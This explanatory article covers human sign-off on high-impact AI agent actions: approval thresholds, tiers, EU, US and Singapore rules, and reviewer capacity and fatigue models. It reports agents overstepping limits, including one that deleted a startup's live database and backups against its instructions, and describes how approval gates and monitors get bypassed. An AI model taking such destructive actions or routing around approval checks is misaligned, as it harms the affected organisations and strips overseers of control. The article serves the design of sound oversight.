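# Human sign-off on high-impact AI actions: approval thresholds, response-time targets and why people bypass slow approvals

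## What is human sign-off on an AI action, and how does an approval gate work?

Human sign-off is a control on AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them change program code, move money, delete data or write to customers. An organisation that runs an agent has to decide which actions it can take immediately and which must wait for a person. An approval gate is the point where the work stops until a named person, or an automated check acting for one, approves or refuses the action. Gates make most sense for high-impact actions, meaning those whose failure would be costly, hard to undo, or a problem for people outside the team that ordered them.

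### One request from start to finish

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to clean up her company's cloud account, the rented servers and storage that its software runs on. The agent removes a few empty test machines, then proposes deleting a database called orders-old, which has had no traffic for sixty days. Nobody on the team remembers that the finance department reads that database once a quarter.

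The model produces a tool call, a short structured message with the name of a tool (delete database) and its arguments (which database, whether to keep a final backup). The call has no effect until other software carries it out, and the approval gate sits between the call and its execution. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* documents an agent-building toolkit that checks each tool call against a policy the developer has written and halts the work if the policy requires human review. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* similarly recommends putting the check at the gateway that the agent's calls must pass through before anything executes.

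The threshold is the rule that sorts the calls. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe it as three stages in a fixed order. Deny rules first block dangerous actions unconditionally, allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and anything neither list covers goes to a person. Actions nobody foresaw therefore reach a person by default. In LangChain's toolkit, the developer lists the tools that must pause, so a tool missing from the list runs without approval. If the engineer's colleagues wrote their policy before the agent had a tool for deleting databases, Huang and Zhou's scheme would hold a call to that tool for approval, while LangChain's would let it run.

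If the gate works, it stops the call. The software then saves the state of the job, so the pause can last a minute or a weekend, and sends the approver a request. AWS recommends that the request describe the action, explain the agent's reasoning, assess the impact, and list what the agent has done so far. For orders-old, the impact assessment is the part that could protect the finance department, provided it covers more than sixty days.

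It is less clear that the approver should see the agent's reasoning. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built an automated reviewer for its coding agent Claude Code, its engineers withheld the agent's explanations because a persuasive rationalisation could lead the reviewer to a bad decision. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewer performed worse on a small test set of real overstepping actions when it also saw the agent's messages and tool output. That reviewer was a model, and people may respond differently, but it still seems unwise to put the agent's case for deletion at the top of the form. Anthropic's engineers also had the reviewer judge what a command would do in practice, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer examines the script. A human approver also needs to know what the script does, because a request to "run cleanup.sh"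 doesn't show her what would happen to orders-old.

Someone must also decide in advance who may approve an action. It could be the engineer who assigned the task, the owner of the database, or whoever is on duty for the live systems. Claude Code asks its user by default, which is quick, but it means the person who wants the job finished also judges whether it is safe. For a database that other departments may depend on, the owner is probably a better choice. The agent should have no part in deciding when to ask for approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, recommends that system designers or operators determine which actions need human approval, and gives deleting critical records as an example.

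The approver can now approve the call as it stands or refuse it, preferably with a reason that goes back to the agent so that it can try something else. She can also edit the call, for instance by switching on the final backup. LangChain gives the example of changing an email's recipient before it is sent. Large edits are riskier than small ones because the model may change its approach in response and run the tool more than once. She can also ask a question before deciding ("who last read from this?"), or escalate the request to someone who knows more.

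The software has to distinguish between these answers. LangChain's toolkit has an option called "respond", for cases where the agent has asked a person a question, and it treats the reply as a successful result. If an approver used it to type "no, leave this alone", she would prevent the deletion, but the model would receive her message as though the tool had run successfully.

If nobody answers in time, the gate's timeout rule determines whether the action is refused, escalated to someone else, or allowed to go ahead. AWS advises escalating to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, and warns that the agent can otherwise stall indefinitely. For a deletion, the safe default is to refuse.

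Problems can also arise when work resumes after a review. LangChain lets developers make a pause conditional, so that only some uses of a tool need review, and the software evaluates the condition again when the work resumes. If the condition no longer requires a review, the tool runs and the software ignores the reviewer's answer, even a refusal. If the pause depended on a live traffic figure, for example, the tool could delete orders-old after the approver had said no. The facts behind an approval can also change during a long wait. An approval given on Friday would not account for someone starting to use the database on Saturday.

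The last part of an approval gate is the log. AWS recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the reason and the time of every decision. The six agencies would prevent agents from writing to logs and would hold any request to delete them until a human has reviewed it. Auditors can use the log, and if it also records the time of each request, the organisation can use it to work out how long approvals take and how often approvers refuse.

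### Use approval and action approval

Use approval is permission to run a tool or workflow at all, such as letting an agent into a cloud account. It usually involves questions about the supplier, the data and the access rights, and it takes days or weeks. Action approval comes later, when the agent is about to take a specific step and needs permission for it. This takes seconds to hours.

People bypass use approval and action approval in different ways. An employee who cannot wait three weeks for use approval can open a personal account with another AI service and paste the work into it, which is known as shadow AI. An employee who faces a prompt for action approval already has the tool. She can most easily get past the prompt by clicking yes without reading, granting a standing permission for all later actions of the same kind, or switching the prompts off, which Claude Code allows through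 a setting labelled as dangerous. Evidence about shadow AI therefore applies to use approval and should not be used to measure what people do at an action gate.

Approving the use of an agent does not replace approving its individual actions. The six agencies describe a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits its access, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alarm. The use approval may have been reasonable when the company gave it, but no one checked the individual payments afterwards.

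Organisations usually grade both kinds of permission. Workflows or actions in an elevated tier may go ahead once a named approver signs off. Those in a restricted tier are blocked by default, and only a senior approver, or two people together, may allow them case by case. In the tidy-up, deleting an unused disk from a test system might count as elevated, and deleting any database on the live systems as restricted. Labels vary between organisations. AWS, for example, sorts actions into "autonomous", "notify" and "approve", where "notify" means that the action proceeds and an operator learns of it. When comparing two companies' policies, it is more useful to look at who has to agree and what happens if they do not than at the names of the tiers.

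### Older forms of the same control

Approval gates come from finance and IT administration. Under two-person control of payments, one employee enters a transfer and a second releases it, so a thief needs an accomplice and the second person has a chance to catch typing errors. The general principle, called segregation of duties, is that no single person should control every stage of a sensitive task. Software teams often apply it by not letting people approve their own changes. Many companies have also added a change advisory board, a committee that approves, postpones or refuses proposed changes to live software systems, often at a regular meeting.

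These controls were developed for people, who propose changes at human speed. An agent can propose more changes in an hour than a weekly committee can review. It is also less clear who the author is. The model wrote the command to delete orders-old, but the engineer set the task and wants it done. If the purpose of segregation is to have a second person with no stake in the result check the change, she is closer to an author than to an independent reviewer.

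The six agencies apply the principle among the agents themselves. They recommend separate roles with clear boundaries, such as one agent that reads and another that acts. They also recommend that several agents approve actions of moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those of high stakes. It is unclear how much independence the extra agents add when they all run on the same model, because they may share its mistakes.

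### Why the stop sits outside the model

An instruction to ask first is only text for the model to process, so an agent with no other restraint may not ask. In an example from Anthropic's own incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a body of code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete the matches, though the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine.

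Something similar to the orders-old case happened at PocketOS, a software start-up, in April 2026. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the live system. The agent then deleted a storage volume that held the live database and the backups. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

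TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the company's chief executive, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. He said the cloud provider's interface let a single call erase a volume and its backups without confirmation, and access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach from one environment into another. If the customer's account is right, the deletion passed through no approval gate.

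A gate has to cover every route to the action. Requiring approval for the "delete database" tool achieves little if the agent can also run shell commands with a key that permits deletion. Anthropic's engineers faced a similar problem with Claude Code. Many users had given it blanket permission to run shell commands, which would have let the most potentially damaging commands bypass the automated reviewer, so the new mode suspends those permissions. In its design criteria for government systems, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency likewise says that agents must be unable to bypass approvals.

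### How a gate fails

Even a gate that no agent can bypass may stop the wrong actions. Its threshold might require approval for every deletion of an empty test machine but not for a change to an access setting that exposes customer records. Whoever wrote the rules had to guess which actions would matter, and the guess may be poor or out of date.

The approver may also answer too late. An engineer who has waited since morning for a decision on the orders-old database very likely has her own password to the cloud account, and she can delete the database by hand faster than she could write a reminder. If she does, the approval step has delayed the work without providing a review.

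An approver may also say yes without looking. Huang and Zhou describe a dilemma in which too many prompts lead users to approve by reflex, while too few let irreversible damage through. An organisation therefore cannot fix a poor threshold just by sending more actions to a person, because the extra requests lengthen the queue and take attention away from the dangerous one. Reflexive approval is also the hardest failure to see from outside. The log shows a name and a time whether or not the approver was careful, so a complete set of approvals does not prove that anyone reviewed the actions.

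## Which AI actions have to wait for a person's approval?

AWS advises against uniform approval rules and recommends matching the review to the risk of each action. The hard part is deciding what counts as risk, because the usual criteria often conflict when applied to the same action.

For example, an online shop's agent might read a server log, email a customer, refund $80, refund $8,000, or drop a production table, which means deleting a table of data that the live shop runs on.

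### The criteria

Reversibility is probably the most common criterion. AWS uses it alongside impact, and so do Huang and Zhou. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft circulated for comment in September, grades twelve classes of action largely by how hard each is to undo. It rates drafting a memo as fully reversible, merging code as semi-reversible, notifying a customer as hard to reverse, and releasing a wire transfer as irreversible.

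However, whether an action can be undone also depends on the circumstances. Dropping a table is a nuisance if the team has a recent backup and knows how to restore it, but a disaster if the backups are deleted along with the data, as happened at PocketOS. A team that labels an action reversible is assuming that its recovery procedures work, and they may not. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, which covers changes to the agents themselves, recommends testing rollback every quarter to find problems before an incident. Hsu and colleagues count a trade as partially reversible while the trader can still cancel it, so an approval rule based on reversibility may need to account for how long an action can be undone.

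Reversibility also can't separate the $80 refund from the $8,000 one. The shop needs a criterion based on the size of the possible loss, and a dollar limit is easy to write and easy for software to check. But a limit on each refund doesn't limit the total. An agent that misreads the returns policy could send a hundred customers $80 each, losing $8,000 without exceeding a $100 limit, and a person could split one large refund into several that each fall below the limit. Hsu and colleagues' list of controls includes transaction caps as well as velocity caps, which restrict how much the agent can do in a given period. Exempting small refunds from approval seems reasonable only with both. The right amounts depend on what a review costs compared with the loss it would prevent.

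Some losses fall on people who had no say in the action. A change to a shared login service can lock out departments that have never heard of the project, whereas an engineer who breaks her own test machine will notice and can fix it. Hsu and colleagues record customer and market impact, and the range of people affected, as separate "modifiers" alongside an agent's level of autonomy. Instead of requiring approval, an organisation can reduce an action's reach. Huang and Zhou describe layers of containment, from an isolated process to limits on network access and spending. In their account, OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI can offer a fully automatic mode because its sandbox, a closed-off working area, contains the damage. A good threshold takes account of where a command will run, because the same delete command might need approval on an engineer's laptop but not in a sandbox.

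Sensitivity of the data matters most for actions that change nothing. If the shop's software writes passwords or card numbers into its error messages, an agent that reads the log gets them, and nobody can undo that disclosure. A scheme based on reversibility will still allow the agent to read the log without approval. Hsu and colleagues give reading no reversibility rating and note that this ignores leakage and theft. Judging only by the type of action, they consider a fully autonomous read-only agent less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, but they add that access to sensitive data can materially raise the read-only agent's risk.

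Approval also matters more when the user didn't ask for the specific action. Suppose a customer-service worker types "refund order 5512 in full" for an $80 order. A confirmation prompt would ask her to repeat a decision she has just made, although it might catch a wrong order number. If she instead types "deal with the complaints in my inbox" and the agent chooses to issue a refund, no person has yet considered whether the customer should get one. The case for asking her is much stronger for the second refund, even though the tool call is identical.

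This criterion only works if the request is specific. In Anthropic's incident with the old branches, the user asked for a clean-up but may not have meant to include the copies on the shared server. The request also has to come from the user. If the agent reads a complaint that ends "please refund me $8,000", that doesn't count, because the customer who wrote it has no authority over the shop's money. Even a clear request from the right person can be a mistake. The engineer with the orders-old database could have asked for that specific deletion without knowing about the finance department. An explicit request is therefore a good reason to skip approval when the consequences fall mainly on the person asking, but a weak one when they fall on others.

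The model's own confidence is the weakest of these criteria because it comes from the same process that may have gone wrong. An agent that asked only when it was unsure would send people fewer pointless requests, but it can be confident and mistaken for the same reason. For example, an agent that sees sixty days without traffic to orders-old and wrongly concludes that nobody uses it will be confident about deleting it. Instructions hidden in a document the agent reads may also leave it confidently doing the wrong thing.

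Even an accurate confidence figure wouldn't measure how much harm a mistake could do. If an agent is 99% sure about each of a thousand deletions, about ten will be wrong, and the figure doesn't show whether those ten are temporary files or customer records. Software outside the model can check an amount, a table's name or the environment where a command will run, but it has no comparable way to check how sure the model should be.

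A model's low confidence can still be a useful reason to request approval when the rules don't require it, as long as high confidence never removes a request that they do require. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent that monitors trading and closes low-scoring alerts itself. It escalates any alert that has an unknown pattern or involves a restricted security (one that the firm limits trading in). The restricted-security rule applies even when the model's confidence is high.

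### How three schemes combine the criteria

In AWS's scheme, an AI can take low-risk, reversible actions autonomously. A medium-risk action goes ahead with the operator's knowledge. High-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval, so even a low-risk action needs it if it can't be undone. AWS also suggests an automated reviewer that filters out requests that break the rules before they reach a person. AWS gives no example actions or amounts, so two companies could adopt the same three tiers and treat the same refund differently.

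Huang and Zhou describe coding agents that sort actions into tiers using lists, checked in the order deny, allow, then ask. They recommend basing the lists on how reversible an action is and how much impact it has. They warn that if the categories are too coarse, the gate holds up safe actions, and if they are too fine, the lists become too much work to maintain. Claude Code adds five permission settings on top of this order, ranging from prompting for everything dangerous to no gates at all. Whether an action waits for approval can therefore depend more on the user's chosen setting than on the lists.

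Unlike AWS's "approve" tier, a deny rule leaves nothing for a person to approve by mistake. If the shop denies all table drops in production, the approver never sees the request. Someone with a good reason to drop a table then has to do it without the agent or get the rule changed. That inconvenience seems acceptable for rare, disastrous actions but not for ones that staff need every week.

Hsu and colleagues start by rating the agent's overall autonomy, using levels adapted from those for self-driving cars. They assign a level to each deployment rather than to the product, because the same agent poses a different risk with read-only access than with production passwords.

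| Level | What the agent does | Who or what takes over if it can't continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the work | Not applicable |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts one at a time | The person |
| T2 | Carries out a multi-step task, with a person approving every material action | The person |
| T3 | Handles a whole task within limits, and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard | The person, after a handoff |
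| T4 | Acts within limits without approval at the time, while software blocks anything outside them | The system, by moving to a tested safe state |

Each deployment also has lists of permitted and prohibited action classes. In one worked example, a T2 coding agent may read code, run tests and open a pull request, which is a proposal to add its changes to the shared code. It may not merge or deploy the changes or alter access controls, and a person approves any merge. Hsu and colleagues cite a report from Stripe, a payments company, that it merges more than 1,300 agent-produced pull requests a week after human review.

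Unusually, Hsu and colleagues' draft would classify a deployment by what its approvers do as well as by its settings, so a T2 agent whose approvers accept everything by reflex counts as T3. They also make the unusual argument that a well-built T4 system, which has no approvals but has firm limits and a tested way to stop safely, may be safer than a T3 system that depends on an inattentive person. Their example of T4 is card-fraud software that approves or declines a payment within milliseconds and would be useless if it had to wait for a person.

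All of this is a proposal, and Hsu and colleagues list as an open question how consistently different reviewers would classify the same agent. Systems with several agents add another difficulty. If one agent retrieves account details, a second prepares a payment and a third submits it, they can move money together even though none of them could do so alone. Applying a threshold to each agent separately could miss this, so Hsu and colleagues would classify and test the system as a whole.

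### Five actions, two schemes

Neither AWS nor Hsu and colleagues mention refunds or dropping database tables, so sorting the shop's five actions takes some interpretation. For the table, we assume that the shop applies AWS's tiers mainly by the size of the possible loss and runs its agent at T2 in Hsu and colleagues' scheme.

| Action | AWS | Hsu and colleagues, at T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Read a log | Autonomous | Read: goes ahead |
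| Send a customer email | Notify | External communication, hard to reverse: waits |
| Refund $80 | Notify | Move funds, irreversible: waits |
| Refund $8,000 | Approve | Move funds, irreversible: waits |
| Drop a production table | Approve | Infrastructure change, irreversible: waits, or blocked if prohibited |

The schemes differ on the email and the small refund. The twelve action classes contain no amounts, so an $80 refund and an $8,000 refund fall into the same class. A shop could argue that $80 isn't "material" and so doesn't need approval even at T2, but it would have to define the term itself.

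The disagreement disappears if the shop reads AWS's wording strictly. Nobody can unsend an email, and a refund is hard to recover, so both would need approval as irreversible actions. AWS's middle tier would then contain little except internal changes. This seems too strict for an $80 refund. The shop can afford to lose that amount, and a daily cap would keep the total small, so the size of the loss is a better guide than reversibility for payments like this.

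Emails are harder to assign to a tier because the category covers very different messages. A dispatch notice from a fixed template hardly needs review. A message in the agent's own words that admits fault for an injury could cost far more than $8,000, yet both use the same "send email" tool. The shop would do better to let templates through and hold free text for approval than to choose one tier for all email.

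Both schemes hold the table drop, but none of the twelve classes mentions deleting data. A hurried administrator might file a table drop under "write internal" because it changes an internal system, and Hsu and colleagues rate that class as reversible. At T2 the call would probably still wait, but at a higher level of autonomy the same mistake could let it run. Under the order deny, allow, then ask, an unlisted drop would still go to a person, which is a strong reason to use that order underneath whatever tiers an organisation adopts.

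### Changes to the agent itself

Every approval threshold depends on the agent staying roughly as it was when someone wrote the rules. Giving the agent a new tool or loosening its settings can do more damage than any single refund, because the change affects every later refund.

AWS has a separate set of tiers for such changes. Small edits to an agent's instructions need only automated tests, while connecting it to a new tool also needs a colleague's review. Changing the model, increasing the agent's autonomy or modifying its guardrails needs approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner. If nobody answers in time, AWS allows low-risk changes to be approved automatically but sends higher-risk ones to a backup approver. Hsu and colleagues similarly describe altering permissions as "risk-amplifying". An agent that can edit its own allow list can in effect approve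 its own actions, so that edit belongs in the restricted tier even if it is only one line and quick to undo.

Another problem for large organisations is that many people create agents. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building them on its internal platform, according to Hsu and colleagues. A central team could hardly negotiate thresholds for each agent. The draft instead recommends a platform-wide ceiling, enforced in software, that no agent can exceed without passing a defined gate. Teams could then choose stricter rules but not looser ones.

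AI laboratories face a version of this question when they use their own models internally. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to covered models that the company has deployed externally, and to internal deployments only in some cases, in connection with the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The process concerns whole deployments, so it is closer to use approval than to action approval.

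### What public rules require

Public rules on human oversight mostly sort AI systems by their use. They rarely specify which individual actions must wait for a person's approval, although the EU has one important exception.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's human-oversight rules for high-risk systems, as they stood on 27 July 2026. This legal category includes many uses in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

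Most of this concerns the ability to intervene. A company could comply with those paragraphs without holding every action for approval, as long as its staff could notice a problem and step in. But a stop button is little use for an action that finishes in a second and can't be undone, so the requirement for effective oversight may in practice mean that a person has to approve such actions first.

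The exception, a restricted tier written into law, is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd with cameras. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A second person who only countersigns the first one's conclusion has not verified it. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in those areas could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exemption may remove the second check for some of the people who need it most.

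None of these duties applies yet. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary of the amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, calls this a significant postponement from the original date of 2 August 2026. The shop's agent may never come under Article 14, because dropping a table in a sales database does not by itself make a system high-risk.

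White House memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets rules for US federal agencies' use of AI. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The term means something different when applied to actions at an approval gate. Under the memorandum, a letter that refuses someone a benefit could qualify even if an appeal would reverse it, while an agent that wiped an agency's archive of press releases probably would not. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the category.

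For high-impact uses, agencies must provide suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability, along with testing, impact assessments and a route of appeal. The memorandum does not require human approval in every case. Its example of an exception is a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm.

An agency's chief AI officer can also waive one or more of the requirements, including human oversight, for a particular system after determining in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The waiver must be recertified every year, and the agency must report it to the White House budget office within 30 days and publish a summary, unless the law or government policy prevents publication. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* notes that pilot programmes can be exempt if they are limited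 in scale, the chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt in or out when possible. It gives April 2026 as the deadline for healthcare agencies to have the minimum practices in place. The waiver procedure is worth copying even outside government, because exceptions to approval rules are probably unavoidable, and a named official, a written reason and an expiry date make it harder for an exception to become permanent by neglect.

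Singapore's guidance comes closest to specifying which agent actions should wait for approval. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends that organisations define checkpoints requiring human approval, such as for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly audit whether the human oversight still works. Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework covers irreversible actions such as making payments, which would seem to include the $80 refund unless the shop set a minimum amount for approval. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement from 22 January, presents the framework as guidance, so a company that let small refunds through without approval would be departing from advice rather than breaking a law.

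### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

All of these schemes sort by some feature of the action or its use. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had adopted a rule based instead on who had made a software change and whether they had used AI. Amazon denied the report.

The report followed problems with Amazon's shopping site. In *‘Proceed with caution’*, a Fortune article, Rogelberg (2026) says that more than 22,000 users reported an outage earlier that month that left customers unable to check out or see prices. Amazon attributed it to "a software code deployment". According to the Financial Times, an internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning widespread damage, and linked them to "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who runs the shopping site's technology, reportedly wrote to staff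 that a weekly meeting would be used partly to introduce new guardrails. One would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes.

Amazon gave Fortune a very different account. It said the meeting was a regular operations review, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. It also said junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

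It is hard to say who is right. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which summarises the Financial Times report, presents the requirement as already in force, whereas Rogelberg says Treadwell planned to introduce it. Both articles include direct quotations about the outages and their causes but only paraphrase the sign-off rule. Perhaps Treadwell proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted. That would explain part of the conflict, but not how a "trend" linked to AI became a single incident. The case is therefore poor evidence that AI-written code caused the outages, or that senior sign-off prevents them.

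The reported rule would be simple to state, and it might suit a company that has just had several failures and can't yet tell which changes are dangerous. A senior engineer may know, for example, that an obscure service supports the checkout page. But the rule would send a junior engineer's AI-assisted spelling correction for review while exempting a senior engineer's AI-assisted rewrite of the payment system. As AI assistance became normal, almost every change by a junior engineer would need review, so the rule would no longer separate risky changes from safe ones. And unless the software recorded the use of AI automatically, an engineer in a hurry could avoid review by not mentioning it.

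AWS, Amazon's cloud division, warns in its guidance on changes to agents that requiring human sign-off for every change creates bottlenecks and gives people a reason to bypass the process. The rule reported at Amazon would have covered only some engineers, but it would have treated their changes to a help page the same as their changes to the checkout.

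## When is a review worth its cost, and how many can reviewers bear?

A company can rank an agent's actions from harmless to dangerous by criteria such as reversibility and the money at stake, but the ranking doesn't show where approval should start. A shop that wants a person to approve refunds above a dollar limit, for example, still has to decide whether to set that limit at $100 or $10,000. A simple formula can help it choose.

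### The break-even loss

Suppose an action has a probability p of being harmful and would cost L if it were. If the agent acts without approval, the expected loss (the average over many such actions) is p × L. A reviewer with catch rate d refuses that share of the harmful actions, so the gate saves p × d × L on average. In return, the organisation pays c for the reviewer's time and w for the wait. A review is worth its cost when

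p × d × L > c + w

Dividing both sides by p × d gives the break-even loss, (c + w) / (p × d). Actions that could cause a larger loss should wait for approval.

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.2% of an agent's actions are harmful, that a review takes three minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour (c = $5), and that the delay costs w = $15. If the reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions, the break-even loss is $20 / (0.002 × 0.9), or about $11,100, so an $8,000 refund would go ahead without approval. But if 1% of large refunds were wrong, the break-even loss for them would fall to about $2,200, and the same refund would need approval.

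Reviewers also refuse some harmless requests. If they wrongly refuse a share f of these, and each refusal costs B in rework or lost business, the right-hand side gains another cost, (1 − p) × f × B. With f = 2% and B = $100, this adds about $2 per request and raises the limit from $11,100 to about $12,200. Wrong refusals matter much more when delay is itself dangerous. If the requests are urgent security fixes and each wrong refusal costs $5,000, the limit rises to about $66,600. Even a low rate of wrong refusals can add a large total cost, because almost all requests are harmless.

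### What a weak reviewer justifies

A catch rate of 90% may be far too high. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that catch rate (d = 0.136), with everything else unchanged, the break-even loss rises to about $73,500.

Actions below $73,500 may still justify a better review. For example, an action that could lose $50,000 has an expected loss of $100 without review. The weak reviewer prevents $13.60 of that and costs $20, so the gate wastes money. That doesn't make the risk acceptable, because a reviewer who caught 90% would prevent $90 of the loss and be worth any cost below that. The organisation could pay for ten more minutes of reading, or send the request to someone who knows the database, and still save more than it spends.

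A weak review can also be worth its cost and still leave too much risk. For an action that could lose $1 million, the expected loss is $2,000. The weak reviewer removes $272 of that for $20, but $1,728 remains. If the action is worth only $500 to the company, it shouldn't run with that reviewer.

The formula misses this because it compares only two options, reviewing and not reviewing. *CASEL* (2026), a proposed controller for agents that use tools, chooses among six: run the action, verify it, try it in a sandbox, ask for clarification, seek approval, or abstain. Like the formula, it starts from probability times consequence, but it gives each option its own remaining chance of failure and its own cost. For the million-dollar action, a tested backup that cut the possible loss to $10,000 would reduce the expected loss from $2,000 to $20, which is lower than either reviewer could achieve.

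### How each request affects the others

The wait and the catch rate both depend on how many other requests the reviewer has, although they are held fixed in the calculation so far.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person, who answers at most one question at a time. Their cost function has separate terms for interrupting her, the time she spends answering, and each period a task remains unfinished. They show that no rule that looks at each task separately can be optimal, because each question can delay the others. Their alternative estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. On 864 synthetic cases, it reduced the total cost by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules.

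Those savings may not carry over to approvals, because the questions in the model concern missing information. An agent can sometimes find that information itself, but it can't grant itself permission. Approval requests still queue in the same way, so w should include the delay each request causes to those behind it. The model also suggests that an agent with other work can reduce w by asking early and continuing that work while it waits.

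The attention a review takes is harder to measure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goals while judging the agent's accuracy and foreseeing the consequences of its steps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents produce more than people can review, and warns that this can begin long before any visible failure.

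Some evidence from real people suggests that performance changes during a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The later readings therefore produced more false alarms. At an approval gate, that would mean more refusals of good actions, but not necessarily more missed dangers. More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, whose testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the worked example, that decline would raise the break-even loss from about $59,000 to $200,000.

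An organisation can include this effect in the threshold. Suppose a reviewer handles 40 requests a day, each with an expected loss of $100, and that one more request lowers her catch rate on those 40 by half a percentage point. The extra request adds 40 × $100 × 0.005 = $20 of expected loss. Her time and the delay together cost another $20, so the full cost of the request is $40. With a 90% catch rate, the break-even loss doubles to about $22,200. A busy team may therefore need a higher limit than a quiet one.

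Unreviewed actions can also affect one another, which lowers the threshold at which review is worth its cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a cost formula in which harm per action rises with the share of actions nobody reviews, because later actions build on earlier mistakes. Without this effect, the best policy under the formula would be to review everything or nothing, depending on whether the expected harm of an action exceeds the cost of reviewing it. With it, some review can be worthwhile even when the expected harm of a single action is smaller than that cost. For an agent whose harm per action is a third of the review cost, the best policy is to review about a fifth of its actions. For a high-stakes agent, it is to review them all, but the formula ignores mistakes the reviewer misses and assumes that the cost per review stays the same regardless of volume,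 and these assumptions fail when reviewers get tired.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a preprint from June, examines what happens when a reviewer tires. It combines measurements of a real guard with a simulation of the reviewer. The guard is software that scores actions for risk and decides which ones go to a person.

The measurements use 125 coding-agent actions that Turan labelled by hand: 42 safe, 52 needing approval and 31 that the guard should block. Many are deliberately difficult. Some hide a destructive command in encoded text, while others, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages, look alarming but are harmless. Fixed rules score the clear cases from 0 to 100, and a language model scores the rest. If an action's score reaches the threshold, the guard sends it to a person.

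Turan assigns a penalty of 50 for running an action that should have been blocked, 5 for running one without the approval it needed, and 1 for asking about a safe action. With these values, sending almost every action to a person gives the lowest total penalty. Turan chose the 50-to-1 ratio, and a smaller one would allow more automatic decisions. But whatever the penalties, the guard could catch every dangerous action only by also sending about 100% of the safe ones to a person. A stronger language model improved the scores only modestly.

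The right answers are also unclear. The 125 labels are one person's judgments, so Turan had a language model label the same actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance officer. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among raters, was 0.52 for the three roles, about halfway between chance agreement (0) and complete agreement (1). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe.

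The 0.52 shows that a change in attitude to risk can change many of the labels, but it doesn't measure how much human approvers disagree, because no people took part in that comparison. If people differ as much, p and d have no single correct value, because approvers would disagree about which refusals are catches and which are wrong. An organisation would have to decide whose judgment to use before it could measure p or d.

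The fatigue result comes from the simulation. Turan's simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, she catches 60% of dangerous actions at a load of 45 and 20% at 65 or more. Turan ran the guard's real scores through this model at different thresholds.

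| Requests before she tires | Share of actions sent to her at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

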